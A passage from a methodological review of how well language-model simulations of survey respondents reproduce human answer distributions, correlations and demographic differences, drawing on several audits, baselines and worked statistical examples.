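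A significance test on a small sample can miss a large difference between human and simulated correlations. With 50 real and 50 simulated respondents, correlations of 0.10 and 0.35 differ by just 1.3 standard errors, which is not significant. To show that two correlations agree, the researcher needs an equivalence test. This means deciding beforehand which differences are too small to matter, say up to 0.10 in either direction, and accepting the simulation only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

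*Links between problem gambling and spending on booster packs* applies an equivalence test to a single Spearman correlation. The bootstrap interval for purchases in physical shops ran from −0.003 to 0.155, within the margin of −0.2 to 0.2, so the researchers could rule out a correlation stronger than 0.2. Narrower margins require larger samples. With a margin of 0.10 and the customary 90 percent interval, two independent samples need about 1,700 people each to have an 80 percent chance of passing, even if the true correlations are identical.

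Testing many pairs produces false alarms. At the usual 5 percent level, a perfect simulation would still show about five significant differences in 100 pairs. Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent. The researcher sorts the p-values (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed), compares the smallest with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Chen and colleagues use, allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of all reported differences to 5 percent. This suits a long list in which many differences are probably real.

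### Baselines and the human ceiling

To judge an agreement score, a researcher needs to know what scores a simpler method and a second sample of real people would each get.

The simplest baseline ignores the profile and draws each answer at random from the human answer distribution for that question. It reproduces every distribution, but every ρ is close to zero, so its score on any measure is the score a simulation can get without linking traits to answers.

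A demographic lookup table stores the distribution of answers for each group, such as women in their thirties with a degree. Chen and colleagues build theirs from half of the respondents and test it on the other half, using a broader group when a narrow one has too little data. A model that can't beat the table adds nothing to what we can predict from group membership alone. When the table is used to test associations, its answers should be drawn at random from each group's distribution. Using each group's majority answer instead produced the 100-point age gap in the invented poll.

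A Gaussian copula also reproduces the links between one answer and another. It takes four steps:

1. Rank the human respondents on each variable and convert every rank to the matching point on a normal (bell-shaped) curve. A person in the middle gets 0, and a person at the 98th percentile gets about 2.
2. Calculate the correlation between these scores for every pair of variables.
3. Draw new sets of scores at random from a joint normal distribution with the same correlations. Each set is one artificial respondent.
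4. Convert each score back into an answer. If 20 percent of people chose option 1 and 30 percent chose option 2, a score of −0.5 falls at the 31st percentile and becomes option 2.

The artificial respondents have the same answer distributions as the human ones and nearly the same rank correlations, although the procedure uses no information about what the questions mean. If age is one of the variables, they also nearly reproduce its ρ with each answer. The copula models only relationships between pairs of variables, so it misses patterns such as a link between age and opinion that exists only among women. Unlike a language model, it also needs human answers to the same questions.

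The human ceiling is the score one group of real people gets when it is compared with another as if it were a simulation. Between two random samples of 1,000 people from the same population, a weak correlation will differ by about 0.04 on average. The ceiling is much lower in smaller samples. In Lee and Wang's data, correlations calculated from 40 real people had a correlation of just 0.81 with those from the full panel, so the models' 0.70 to 0.73 is better than it looks. But the researchers didn't compare the models with a statistical baseline, and a simple method might have done as well.

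### An audit of 37 models

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used both baselines and ceilings. Their human data came from a spring 2020 survey in which 263 employees in Lithuania answered 68 questions about workplace change, engagement and performance. They tested 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and 22 open-weight models. Each model filled in the questionnaire in Lithuanian using profiles of the same 100 employees. Each profile gave 11 details, such as age, education, sector and whether the person was a manager.

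The overall score runs from 0 to 1. Answer distributions and correlations between questions count for a quarter each. The internal consistency of scales and the indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement count for a fifth each. Demographic effects make up the remaining tenth. To score demographic effects, the researchers compared eight pairs of groups, such as managers and other staff, on 12 scales. They took the share of differences with the same sign as in the human data and multiplied it by a factor that falls as the average size of the differences moves away from the human average.

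| | Overall | Answer distributions | Correlations between questions | Demographic effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Held-out fifth of the human sample | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Copula built from the other 163 people | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Best language model (MiniMax M3) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Independent sampling | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

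The best model only matched the copula, and the other 36 scored lower, down to 0.59 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The copula was built from 163 people's answers, while the models had none, so a model that matches it is useful to a researcher with no human data but adds little for one who already has 163 completed questionnaires. The ranking also changes with the weights. When the indirect effect and the demographic effects count for more, MiniMax M3 scores 0.80 and the copula 0.70.

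Independent sampling scores 0.40 on demographic correlations with no link between traits and answers, because about half the signs come out right by chance. Even the real answers of the 100 people score only 0.67. MiniMax M3's 0.52 is therefore a little less than halfway from the no-knowledge baseline to the best possible result. Claude Opus 4.7, which came fourth overall, scored 0.34, below independent sampling. The human sample was too small for a firm conclusion, since 81 percent of the group comparisons could not reliably detect a small difference.

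The researchers also changed one detail of each profile and had the models answer again. Turning a manager into an ordinary employee, or the reverse, moved the answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real managers and employees. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with 0.44 in the human data, although that figure rests on only 15 people with secondary education. Changing gender moved them by 0.06, and the human data showed no significant gender difference. On average, the models did not exaggerate these effects, but the comparison depends on how effect size is calculated. Dividing the shift for managers by its variation between simulated respondents, instead of by the human spread, gives 1.07, because the models moved almost everyone by a similar amount.

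Links between the scales, by contrast, were too strong. In 67 percent of the pairs of related scales, the simulated answers correlated too closely for the two scales to count as measuring different things, compared with 33 percent among the employees. The median indirect effect was 0.42 in the simulated answers and 0.16 among the employees. A simple classifier could tell every model's respondents from real ones almost perfectly, but not the copula's. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews similar findings, including simulated philosophers whose answers to different questions correlate too strongly. The audit covers one small sample from one country, so its ranking of models may not carry over to political opinions.

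### Matching whole respondents

A simulation can have the right answer distributions and still consist of people unlike any who exist. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, look for this by treating a person's answers to 100 questions as a single point. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers, where 0 means the same answer and 1 means opposite ends of the scale. If the options have no order, any two different answers are 1 apart. The respondent coverage gap (RCG) is

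RCG = D(human to simulated) / D(human to human)

The numerator of the RCG uses the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated respondent, and the denominator uses the distance to the nearest other real person. D is the 95th percentile of those distances, so the RCG mainly reflects the people the sample represents worst. An RCG of 1 means the simulated sample comes as close to real people as another human sample would.

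The human data came from 2,594 Americans in the World Values Survey and 5,453 in the 2024 American National Election Studies. The researchers formed 730 groups from the first survey and 603 from the second, each with at least 100 people who shared up to eight traits. Six models, mostly small or inexpensive ones such as GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4 12B, then simulated 100 respondents per group.

| RCG (lower is better) | World Values Survey | Election survey |
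|---|---|---|
| Separate human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent sampling within each group | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

Independent sampling within a group is in effect a demographic lookup table, and all six models did worse than it. The baselines had an advantage because the researchers built them from the same groups they were scored on. When the researchers instead used other members of those groups, the models still did worse, except that Llama 3.3 70B tied with independent sampling on the election survey.

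Much of the models' error came from wrong answer distributions. After the researchers adjusted the models' answers to match the human distribution on each question, the models scored 1.13 to 1.15 on the World Values Survey and 1.18 to 1.23 on the election survey. These scores are better than those from independent sampling, so the models' answers contain some information about which opinions go together, but they are still worse than the copula's. Even with 10,000 respondents per group, the three models tested at that size scored 1.09 to 1.13 on part of the World Values Survey, while independent sampling scored 1.00. The stronger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat independent sampling on the election survey, but no model beat the copula in any setting.

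Kumagae and Kaneko also found that the correlation score of Williams and colleagues misses links between one person's answers, because it is calculated from group results. On this score, two questions correlate if the groups that score high on one also score high on the other. Shuffling each question's answers among the members of a group destroys the links within each person's answers but leaves the score unchanged. It also preserves links between the answers and the traits that define the groups. In the World Values Survey, independent sampling scored 0.994, and one half of the human data scored 0.995 against the other half. To find out whether people who value family also respect authority, a researcher has to calculate the correlation across individuals.

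### Checks before paying for a survey

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose checks that need few human answers or none. They had nine language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini, rate 160 claims on a six-point scale for the harm each claim could do to specific groups. The models answered as a man, as a woman and as an average person.

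The average person's rating should lie between the men's and the women's. If men average 2 and women 4, a population of men and women cannot average 5. A stricter version requires a single mix of men and women, such as half and half, to explain the average for every claim on a topic. Of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, only 12 passed the basic check when the researchers required 80 percent of claims to comply, and 19 passed the stricter one. More may have passed the stricter version because it only required that the test find no significant deviation. The basic check is also hard to pass when a model gives men and women almost the same opinions, because the average must then fall within a narrow range.

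Another check compares simulated gender gaps with experts' expectations that men and women will agree on obvious statements, such as that a circle is round, but differ on claims about abortion. No model met both expectations. The three GPT-3.5 versions produced gaps of 0.36 to 0.72 points on obvious statements, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 mini produced almost none on abortion. Passing again depended on statistical significance, so Mistral Large failed on abortion with a nonsignificant gap of 0.53, while GPT-4.1 passed with a smaller but significant gap of 0.43.

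Comparing the models with about 1,600 human ratings produced similar results. The GPT-3.5 versions tended to exaggerate gender gaps on less divisive topics such as entertainment, and the other six models understated them on divisive ones. On abortion, GPT-5 mini's gap was 1.89 points below the human one. Further training GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims made its gender gaps consistent with both the experts' expectations and the human ratings, but its pass rate on the basic consistency check fell from 44 to 19 percent. A model can therefore have the right gap between men and women even when its ratings for an average person don't fit any mixture of its ratings for men and women.

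## Demographic differences in simulated and real surveys

Neumann and colleagues found that simulated gender gaps were too wide on some topics and too narrow on others. Among studies of other traits, some report that language models exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, others report that models understate them, and several found differences in the wrong direction. Much of the disagreement comes from which questions the researchers chose and how they measured differences.

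In an early comparison, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the characteristics of real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and had it rate how warmly each person felt towards various groups. According to a review by Li and colleagues, the simulated answers came close to the survey averages but varied less than the real ones. The regressions mentioned earlier often showed different links between traits and answers in the two datasets, sometimes with opposite signs. A political scientist who relied on the simulated data could therefore have estimated a group's overall popularity correctly but misjudged which people liked it. The simulation also did worse when the profiles left out party and ideology.

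### Exaggerated differences

Chen and colleagues report the largest exaggerations. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. Four models answered them: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each American profile gave seven facts about a person, including party and political views, and each international profile gave five, including country. Depending on the prompt, the model either chose a single answer for the person or gave a probability for each option.

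For each question and trait, the researchers calculated a stereotyping index, which is the share of variation in answers explained by the trait (η²) among simulated respondents minus the same share among real ones. A positive value means the association is exaggerated in the simulated answers. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent in the simulated answers. The simulated answers would suggest a deep political divide over banks, but the share of real people with a great deal of confidence in them ranged only from 13 to 24 percent across the seven political categories. On whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in real answers and 60 to 69 percent in simulated ones.

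These are the extreme cases. On the American questions, the median index was between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the model and the prompt. Those medians cover only three questions (happiness, gender roles and banks), because the researchers treated the other seven as having no order. Some of the typical exaggeration may be due to chance, which, as calculated earlier, produces an η² of about 0.06 with seven political categories. But chance can't explain the result for banks, where the difference is more than ten times that large. Chance could distort the comparisons between countries more. The international sample averaged 91 people per question. If they came from all 63 countries, a country label with no effect would have an expected η² of 0.69 in a single run. A bootstrap interval that excludes zero doesn't rule out chance, because every bootstrap sample contains the same small groups.

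The same team worked out what would happen if a company used the simulated answers to find which group is most likely to hold an attitude and how far that group is ahead of the least likely group. In Sonnet 4.6's single answers, this gap was typically 2.3 times as wide as the real one on the American questions and 2.5 times as wide on the international ones. Across all four models, the median ratios ranged from 1.3 to 4.7. With Sonnet's answers, the company would have picked the wrong group in 50 percent of the American comparisons and 72 percent of the international ones. In 28 percent of the international comparisons, Sonnet's answers showed a gap of at least 25 points where the real one was 10 points or less. This figure reached 41 percent for two of the other models.

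Small samples inflate these figures too, because the gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to grow when each group contains few people. If exactly half of the people in every political category agreed with a statement, a perfect simulation of 100 people, spread evenly over seven categories, would still show an average gap of about 36 points between the highest and lowest categories. One category would also appear "most supportive" when none is. The shares of wrong groups and invented splits are therefore probably too high, but some individual errors are far too large to be explained by sampling. For example, on a World Values Survey question about whether the government or people themselves should be responsible for providing for everyone, real education groups differed by less than 5 points and simulated ones by 74, with a confidence interval from 60 to 86.

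In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, the models reacted slightly to gender, although the real employees showed no significant gender difference. The researchers warn especially about using simulated people to test whether a hiring or lending system treats groups equally. If the simulated groups differ in ways that real ones don't, a company could certify a biased system as fair.

Pew Research Center used much richer profiles, giving a model each panel member's demographics and earlier answers and having it complete new questionnaires as that person (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026, *Necessary for What?*). The simulated respondents still tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to give some answers almost universally (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). The simulation was especially prone to errors for some groups, including Republicans and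 Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*).

Wang and colleagues point out that Pew drew one answer per person, which can turn a common attitude into a nearly unanimous one. This is a problem only if the method favours the most likely option, as in the invented poll, where giving everyone their group's majority answer widened the age gap from 40 points to 100. Drawing answers at random in proportion to their probabilities would leave the gap unchanged. Single answers can't fully explain the exaggeration, because Chen and colleagues also found it when the models wrote out probabilities. Sonnet's median index on the American questions was 0.10 with probabilities and 0.08 with single answers.

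### Understated differences

In their own tests, Wang and colleagues found that models make groups look too similar. They used two American surveys, one from 2019 about economic inequality (1,000 respondents, 63 questions) and one from 2023 about national identity (1,513 respondents, 27 questions). Eleven open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters answered for each respondent. The prompt contained eight of the respondent's answers to other questions and 15 demographic details, including income, race and religion but not party or ideology.

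The team examined only differences in the human data that were at least 5 percentage points wide and had a confidence interval that excluded zero. This left 1,281 comparisons between groups in the inequality survey and 1,268 in the other. A simulation reproduced a difference if the simulated difference met the same standard in the same direction. In the inequality survey, the typical model reproduced 42 percent of the differences and missed 55 percent. In both surveys, its differences were typically about a fifth as large as the real ones. For three in ten differences, a researcher using the simulated answers would have concluded that the two groups were practically the same. For example, White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to reject reducing inequality as a federal priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

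Selecting clear differences makes the differences in the human answers look somewhat larger than they are, because some were clear only by chance. Any method of prediction will then seem to understate them. A fairer standard is the statistical model that the team fitted to human answers, using the same profiles and earlier answers. It recovered 74 percent of the typical difference in the inequality survey and 55 percent in the identity survey, compared with 21 percent for the language models in both. The language models do flatten differences, but part of the gap between 21 and 100 percent comes from how the team chose its comparisons. The statistical model also learned from other people's answers to the same question, which a researcher with a new question would not have.

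The result depended heavily on the question's topic. The researchers divided the inequality survey into questions about people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, and questions about their attitudes, such as what the government ought to provide.

| Differences reproduced | Typical language model | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances, all 474 | 76% | 92% |
| Attitudes, all 807 | 22% | 77% |
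| Circumstances, 20 points or more | 92% | 99% |
| Attitudes, 20 points or more | 34% | 94% |

The typical model's differences between religious groups were 63 percent as large as the real ones for circumstances, but they disappeared for attitudes. Differences by ethnic origin in the identity survey also almost disappeared. This analysis was exploratory, and the team separated circumstances from attitudes based on the wording of the questions, but the contrast is so large that reclassifying a few questions is unlikely to remove it.

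In each of the five model families the team tested at two sizes, the larger version reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the differences in the inequality survey. The team also ran three commercial models on that survey, including GPT-6.1 Terra. The best of the fourteen models reproduced about 60 percent of the differences, while the statistical model reproduced 82 percent.

### Whether exaggeration and flattening conflict

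Some of the conflict is about words. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) wrote that language models "flatten" identity groups, by which they meant that a model portrays the members of a group as more alike than they are. Aspen Wang's team, which explains this distinction in *Necessary for What?*, uses the same word for differences between groups that become too small. As the eight-person example showed, answers that vary too little within groups can exaggerate a demographic association. This can happen even while the gap between groups shrinks, as in another invented example, with two equally large groups and a scale from 0 to 10:

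| | Group averages | Standard deviation within groups | Gap | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.5 and 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 6% |
| Simulation with the right gap | 4.5 and 5.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Simulation with half the gap | 4.75 and 5.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |

The last simulation would correctly count as exaggerated on the stereotyping index, because knowing someone's group tells us far more about their simulated answer than about their real one. It would also correctly count as flattened on the ratio that Wang's team used, because the groups' simulated answers are too close together.

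This doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Chen and colleagues also compared gaps in percentage points and found them too wide. The choice of questions probably explains more of it. Wang's team started from real differences, so it could not have found one that the model invented. Chen's team included traits that are barely related to the answers, such as politics on a question about confidence in banks, and for those traits almost any association the model adds is an exaggeration. A model that produced a 20-point gap on every question would exaggerate a real gap of 5 points and understate a real gap of 40, so each team could find the error it reported in the same set of answers.

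The studies also used different profiles. The most extreme American exaggerations involved political views, which Wang's team left out of its profiles. The eight earlier answers in those profiles seem to matter less, since the typical model reproduced 40 percent of the differences in the inequality survey without them, about as many as with them. The choice of models doesn't fully explain the different results either, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B.

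*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) provides a better test of these explanations because it uses the same models on many topics. It compares three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models compressed the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Different models sometimes distorted the same group's answer to the same question in different ways. These results support the explanation based on questions and are evidence against any general tendency to exaggerate or flatten differences, so researchers can't repair a simulated survey by applying one correction to every gap, such as halving it.

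Ratto also found that the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than a baseline that gave every group the real survey's overall average. This result doesn't show how much of the models' error lies in the differences between groups, because the baseline uses the real average, which the models had to estimate. A model that reproduced those differences perfectly could still be less accurate than the baseline if all its answers were too high by the same amount.

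The two studies seem to disagree about how well models reproduce differences in people's circumstances. The models that Ratto tested erased some differences in access to services and other lived experience, while Wang's team found that differences in circumstances mostly survived. Wang and colleagues suggest that circumstances such as savings follow closely from income, age and education, which were all in their profiles. Access to a service may depend more on where people live and how institutions treat them, which is harder to guess from a profile.

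### Reversed differences

A researcher may still learn which group scores higher from a simulated difference of the wrong size, but will get the wrong answer if the difference is reversed. In the four countries that Li and colleagues studied, adults under 35 were lonelier on average than people aged 65 or over. The profiles contained only a country, an age group and the date of the survey. The researchers asked each model for 150 sets of answers per age group in each country, using three versions of the prompt. The table shows the older group's average loneliness minus the younger group's, so negative numbers mean that younger people are lonelier. For the last column, GPT-5.6 Terra estimated the distribution of scores in each age group directly instead of playing a respondent.

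| | Survey | Mistral Small 4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra | Terra, direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | 0.93 | −0.93 | −0.23 | −0.95 |
| Italy | −0.89 | 1.23 | −0.86 | 0.65 | −0.85 |
| Poland | −1.10 | 1.37 | −0.63 | 0.39 | −0.59 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | 0.03 | −0.74 | −0.47 | −0.69 |

Mistral clearly reversed the age difference in loneliness in three countries, and Terra did so in two. Both models overestimated how lonely older people are in every country, by about 0.6 to 2 points, but were usually within half a point for younger people. This pattern fits the stereotype that older people are lonely, although the experiment can't show that the stereotype caused it. Mistral's group averages were closer to the survey in all four countries when the prompt didn't mention age.

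DeepSeek got the direction of the gap right in every country and nearly matched its size in France and Italy, but both of its averages were too low in every country. A table of gaps alone would therefore have made it look much more accurate than it was. In Italy, both averages were about 0.8 points too low, so the errors almost cancelled in the gap, as in the French example given earlier. In France, errors also cancelled across versions of the prompt. The gap was 0.55 points too high with one version and 0.20 and 0.17 too low with the others, so on average it was only 0.06 too high.

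The size of the error also depends on the human reference sample. In a separate survey of volunteers from online panels, the French gap was −0.52, about half as large as in the probability sample. Measured against that survey, DeepSeek's −0.93 would overstate the gap. The gap had the same direction in both surveys in all four countries, so the reversals don't depend on which survey is used as the reference.

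Many of the reversals that Wang and colleagues found involved religion or ethnic origin. About one in nine of the differences that their models detected pointed the wrong way, but the share was about a quarter for religion in the inequality survey and almost half for ethnic origin in the identity survey. For example, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models simulated atheists as more likely to say so. Six models simulated people of Mexican origin as less likely than people of English origin to think that American ancestry is important for being truly American, when in fact they were more likely to. The statistical model didn't make that mistake. The language models may have relied on associations from their training text.

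Giving a model more information about the respondent can reduce its average error but make it get the direction of more group differences wrong. When Llama 3.1 8B received the full demographic profile in the inequality survey, its average error in the differences between groups fell by 1.9 points, but 104 more differences pointed the wrong way.

### Differences that simulations recover

Models did best with income. In the inequality survey, the typical model's differences between income groups were 71 percent as large as the real ones, and fewer than one in ten of those it detected were in the wrong direction. All eleven models reproduced the income difference in who has a retirement account. In the Baltimore survey discussed earlier, Bafna and colleagues also recovered which questions would divide city and county residents. These models can therefore reproduce demographic associations, at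 least where the trait has a direct and familiar connection with the answer.

Wang and colleagues also tested where the correct differences came from. They kept each person's eight earlier answers in the prompt but replaced the demographic profile with that of another random respondent. If the model worked out a person's situation from the earlier answers, its simulated answers for real high earners should still have differed from those for real low earners. If it relied on the profile, its answers should have varied with the income given in the prompt.

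The simulated answers followed the income in the prompt more closely than the respondents' actual incomes. Among real respondents, those with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those with $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the simulated answers, the gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped respondents by the income in the prompt and 2 points when they grouped them by actual income. Across the whole inequality survey, the typical model reproduced 36 percent of the real differences with the first grouping and 12 percent with the second. The statistical model also followed the profile but made more use of the earlier answers, and it reproduced 27 percent with the second grouping.

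This is no problem for someone who only wants to know the gap between income groups, provided the model portrays rich and poor people accurately. But it weakens a popular method of validation, in which researchers check whether a simulation reproduces well-known demographic differences and then trust it on new questions. A model can pass that check using learned patterns in what each group usually says, and these patterns may not extend to a question nobody has asked before.

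Role-play can also lose information that a model has. In Italy, Terra reversed the age gap in loneliness when it answered as individual people, but its direct estimate of the gap was −0.85, close to the survey's −0.89. Its direct estimates of the averages for both age groups in France and Italy were also within about 0.15 points of the real ones. Li and colleagues found that, for Mistral and Terra, direct estimates of the gap were more accurate than role-play in all four countries. For DeepSeek, role-play gave more accurate gaps but less accurate averages. The survey dates from 2022, so its results may have been in the models' training data. Still, a researcher who only needs group averages should try asking for them directly before building a sample of simulated people.

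### Small groups and small changes to the prompt

The smallest groups tend to have the largest errors. In its first test, the survey company Verasight compared 1,500 simulated responses with 1,500 real ones, weighted the same way. Morris reports in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* that the average error for the whole population ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model, while the error for demographic subgroups averaged 8 points. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* later reported an average subgroup error of 10 points, with errors of up to 30 points for the smallest groups. Morris and colleagues describe an earlier simulation that missed Donald Trump's approval rating by about four points but had an average error of roughly 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents.

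Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits commercially if simulated ones fail. Pew Research Center's work also relies on interviewing people, but the academic studies, which have no surveys to sell, found large errors too. The human figures for small groups are also uncertain. In a sample of 1,500, a group of 150 people has a margin of error of about 8 points and a group of 50 about 14, even before weighting. Some of the 8 or 10 points is therefore sampling error, although an error of 30 points is not. These averages also ignore the direction of each error, so they can't show whether the simulation exaggerated or flattened the differences between groups. But if a group is off by 15 points when the whole sample is off by 4, its position relative to everyone else must also be wrong.

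In the ten surveys Ratto used, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Rare combinations of traits, such as an unusual pairing of religion and ethnic origin, are harder to test because a survey may include only a few people who have them. Wang and colleagues excluded many comparisons between small groups for this reason, and suspect that the flattening in such groups may be worse than they measured.

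Prompt changes that would mean nothing to a human respondent can also alter the results. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in the American survey, 9.8 percent of Sonnet 4.6's answers and 10.8 percent of Haiku 4.5's changed. Rerunning the same prompt changed 1.1 and 2.6 percent, respectively. Rewriting the list of demographic facts as a sentence changed about 9 percent. On the international questions, reversing the options changed 14.3 percent of Sonnet's answers and 22.6 percent of Haiku's.

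Such changes don't always cancel out across a large sample. In the loneliness study, the three versions of the prompt differed only in their opening words, such as "answer the following survey as" and "take the perspective of". In France, GPT-5.6 Terra's age gap was −0.82 with one version and 0.50 with another. The lowest and highest Swedish values were even further apart, at −1.70 and 0.90. A researcher who tried only one version could have reported that older Swedes are much less lonely than younger ones, or clearly lonelier.

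## Ranking groups correctly and predicting individuals

Suppose people in three countries rate their trust in the police on a scale from 0 to 10, and the national averages are 2, 3 and 4. A simulation of the same people produces averages of 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Both sets of averages put the countries in the same order, so ρ across countries is 1, although the simulated differences are half as large as the real ones. This ρ also doesn't measure how well the simulation predicts individuals, because shuffling the simulated answers among the people within each country would leave every average unchanged. With just three countries, a random order would have a one in six chance of producing a ρ of 1.

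### Why averages correlate more strongly than answers

Averaging cancels out individual differences, and the three-country example shows how much this can raise a correlation. Suppose that human answers have a standard deviation of 2 within each country, that simulated answers have a standard deviation of 1, and that the two are unrelated among people from the same country. If the researcher averages *n* people per country, the Pearson correlation between the human and simulated figures will be roughly

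r = (1/3) / √[ (2/3 + 4/n) × (1/6 + 1/n) ]

Here 1/3 is the covariance between the two sets of national averages, 2/3 and 1/6 are their variances, and 4/n and 1/n are the variances that individual differences add. The correlation is 0.14 for single answers, 0.63 for averages of 10 people and 0.94 for averages of 100. In all three cases, the simulation contains no information about a person except their country.

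Pooling several questions can also produce a high correlation. In another invented example, two people answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model gives both of them the average answer to each question.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Person B | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Prediction for both | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Every prediction is wrong by one point, and the model predicts the same answers for both people. The six predictions still have a correlation of 0.86 with the six answers, because some questions get higher answers than others. Calculating the correlation for each person across the three questions also hides the problem, giving an average of 0.90. Only calculating it separately for each question exposes the problem, because the predictions for a question don't vary and the correlation is therefore undefined.

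### Thirty European countries

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Chuyao Wang, 2026) measured all of these correlations on the same data. The human answers came from the European Social Survey, a probability survey that asked people in 30 countries the study's 42 questions. Two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, simulated the answers of 685 people per country. The full profiles covered 20 characteristics, including country, age, education, income and political orientation.

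Across all 1,260 country-question pairs, Qwen's averages correlated at 0.82 with the human averages. But this figure combines questions on 1-to-4 scales with questions on 0-to-10 scales, so much of the agreement comes from the difference in scale length. When Wang calculated the correlation across countries for each question separately, the median was 0.44. The model did best on trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, with correlations near 0.80. On 11 questions, it tended to rank the countries backwards.

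Within countries, the models could barely distinguish one person from another. The median correlation between a person's simulated and real answers was at most 0.03 for either model, whether it answered as the person or predicted the person's answer. A regression on five demographic traits reached 0.21, although it had the advantage of being fitted to the human answers. When Wang reran the simulation, 95 percent of the variation among simulated people from the same country was random variation between runs.

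A close match between human and simulated national averages also did not indicate good individual predictions. For each country, Wang correlated the human and simulated averages across the 42 questions. The correlation was 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel, but the average correlation across individuals was 0.01 in Switzerland and 0.08 in Israel. A researcher who used the national averages to choose between these countries for a study of individuals would have picked Switzerland, where the individual predictions were worse.

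Wang then varied the profile to find out where the agreement on averages came from.

| Profile given to Qwen | Median correlation across countries |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and year of birth | −0.03 |
| Gender, age, year of birth and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Full profile | 0.44 |

The country name accounted for nearly all the agreement. Adding political or socioeconomic details to the short profile lowered the correlation, so the model used those details but made wrong inferences from them. On the 29 questions whose scales run in the expected direction, the median correlation was 0.56 with the true country name, 0.40 without a name and 0.34 with a false one. Wang concludes that the model applies a single expectation to everyone from a country. The experiment can't show whether that expectation comes from survey results in the training text or from national stereotypes.

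Most of the backwards rankings had a simpler cause. The prompts for 39 of the questions gave the scale only as a range of numbers, such as "1-5", and on 13 questions a higher number means less of what the question asks about. For example, one question asks whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, with 1 meaning strong agreement and 5 strong disagreement. A model that treats 5 as strong agreement will rank tolerant countries as intolerant, and Qwen's correlation on this question was −0.82. Ten of the 11 backwards rankings involved such scales.

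In another experiment with 22 questions, Wang named both ends of the scale in words. Adding the country's name had made the rankings worse on the reversed scales when the prompt gave only numbers, but with named endpoints it improved them on 8 of the 10 reversed scales in the main comparison and on all the other questions. The median correlation across individuals also rose, from 0.01 to 0.08. Human respondents see the full labels on a card, so the original prompts had given the model a harder task. Some published failures of simulated respondents may therefore have occurred because the prompts did not explain the scale.

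Even when a simulation ranks countries fairly well, a simpler method may do as well or better. Wang predicted each country's average from the averages of other countries in its region. These predictions had a median correlation of 0.55 with the true averages, compared with 0.44 for Qwen when given full profiles and 0.52 when given only the country's name. Their typical error was 6 percent of the scale, while Qwen's was 18 percent, and they were closer on 41 of the 42 questions. The regional method needs survey results from neighbouring countries, so a model could still be useful where nobody has asked the question before. Both models are also far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, which might do better.

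### From written replies to a ranking of products

Semantic-similarity rating, which PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive, is also used to rank averages, in this case the average scores of product ideas. It compares free-text replies with reference statements, such as "I would definitely buy this" for 5 and "I would definitely not buy this" for 1.

 

Suppose a reply's similarities to the five reference statements for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.70. One way to turn these into a rating is to subtract the lowest value from each and divide the results by their sum. The reply then counts as 8 percent of a 2, 23 percent of a 3, 38 percent of a 4 and 31 percent of a 5, for an average of 3.9. Adding up these shares across all simulated consumers gives the product's answer distribution, and products are ranked by their average rating.

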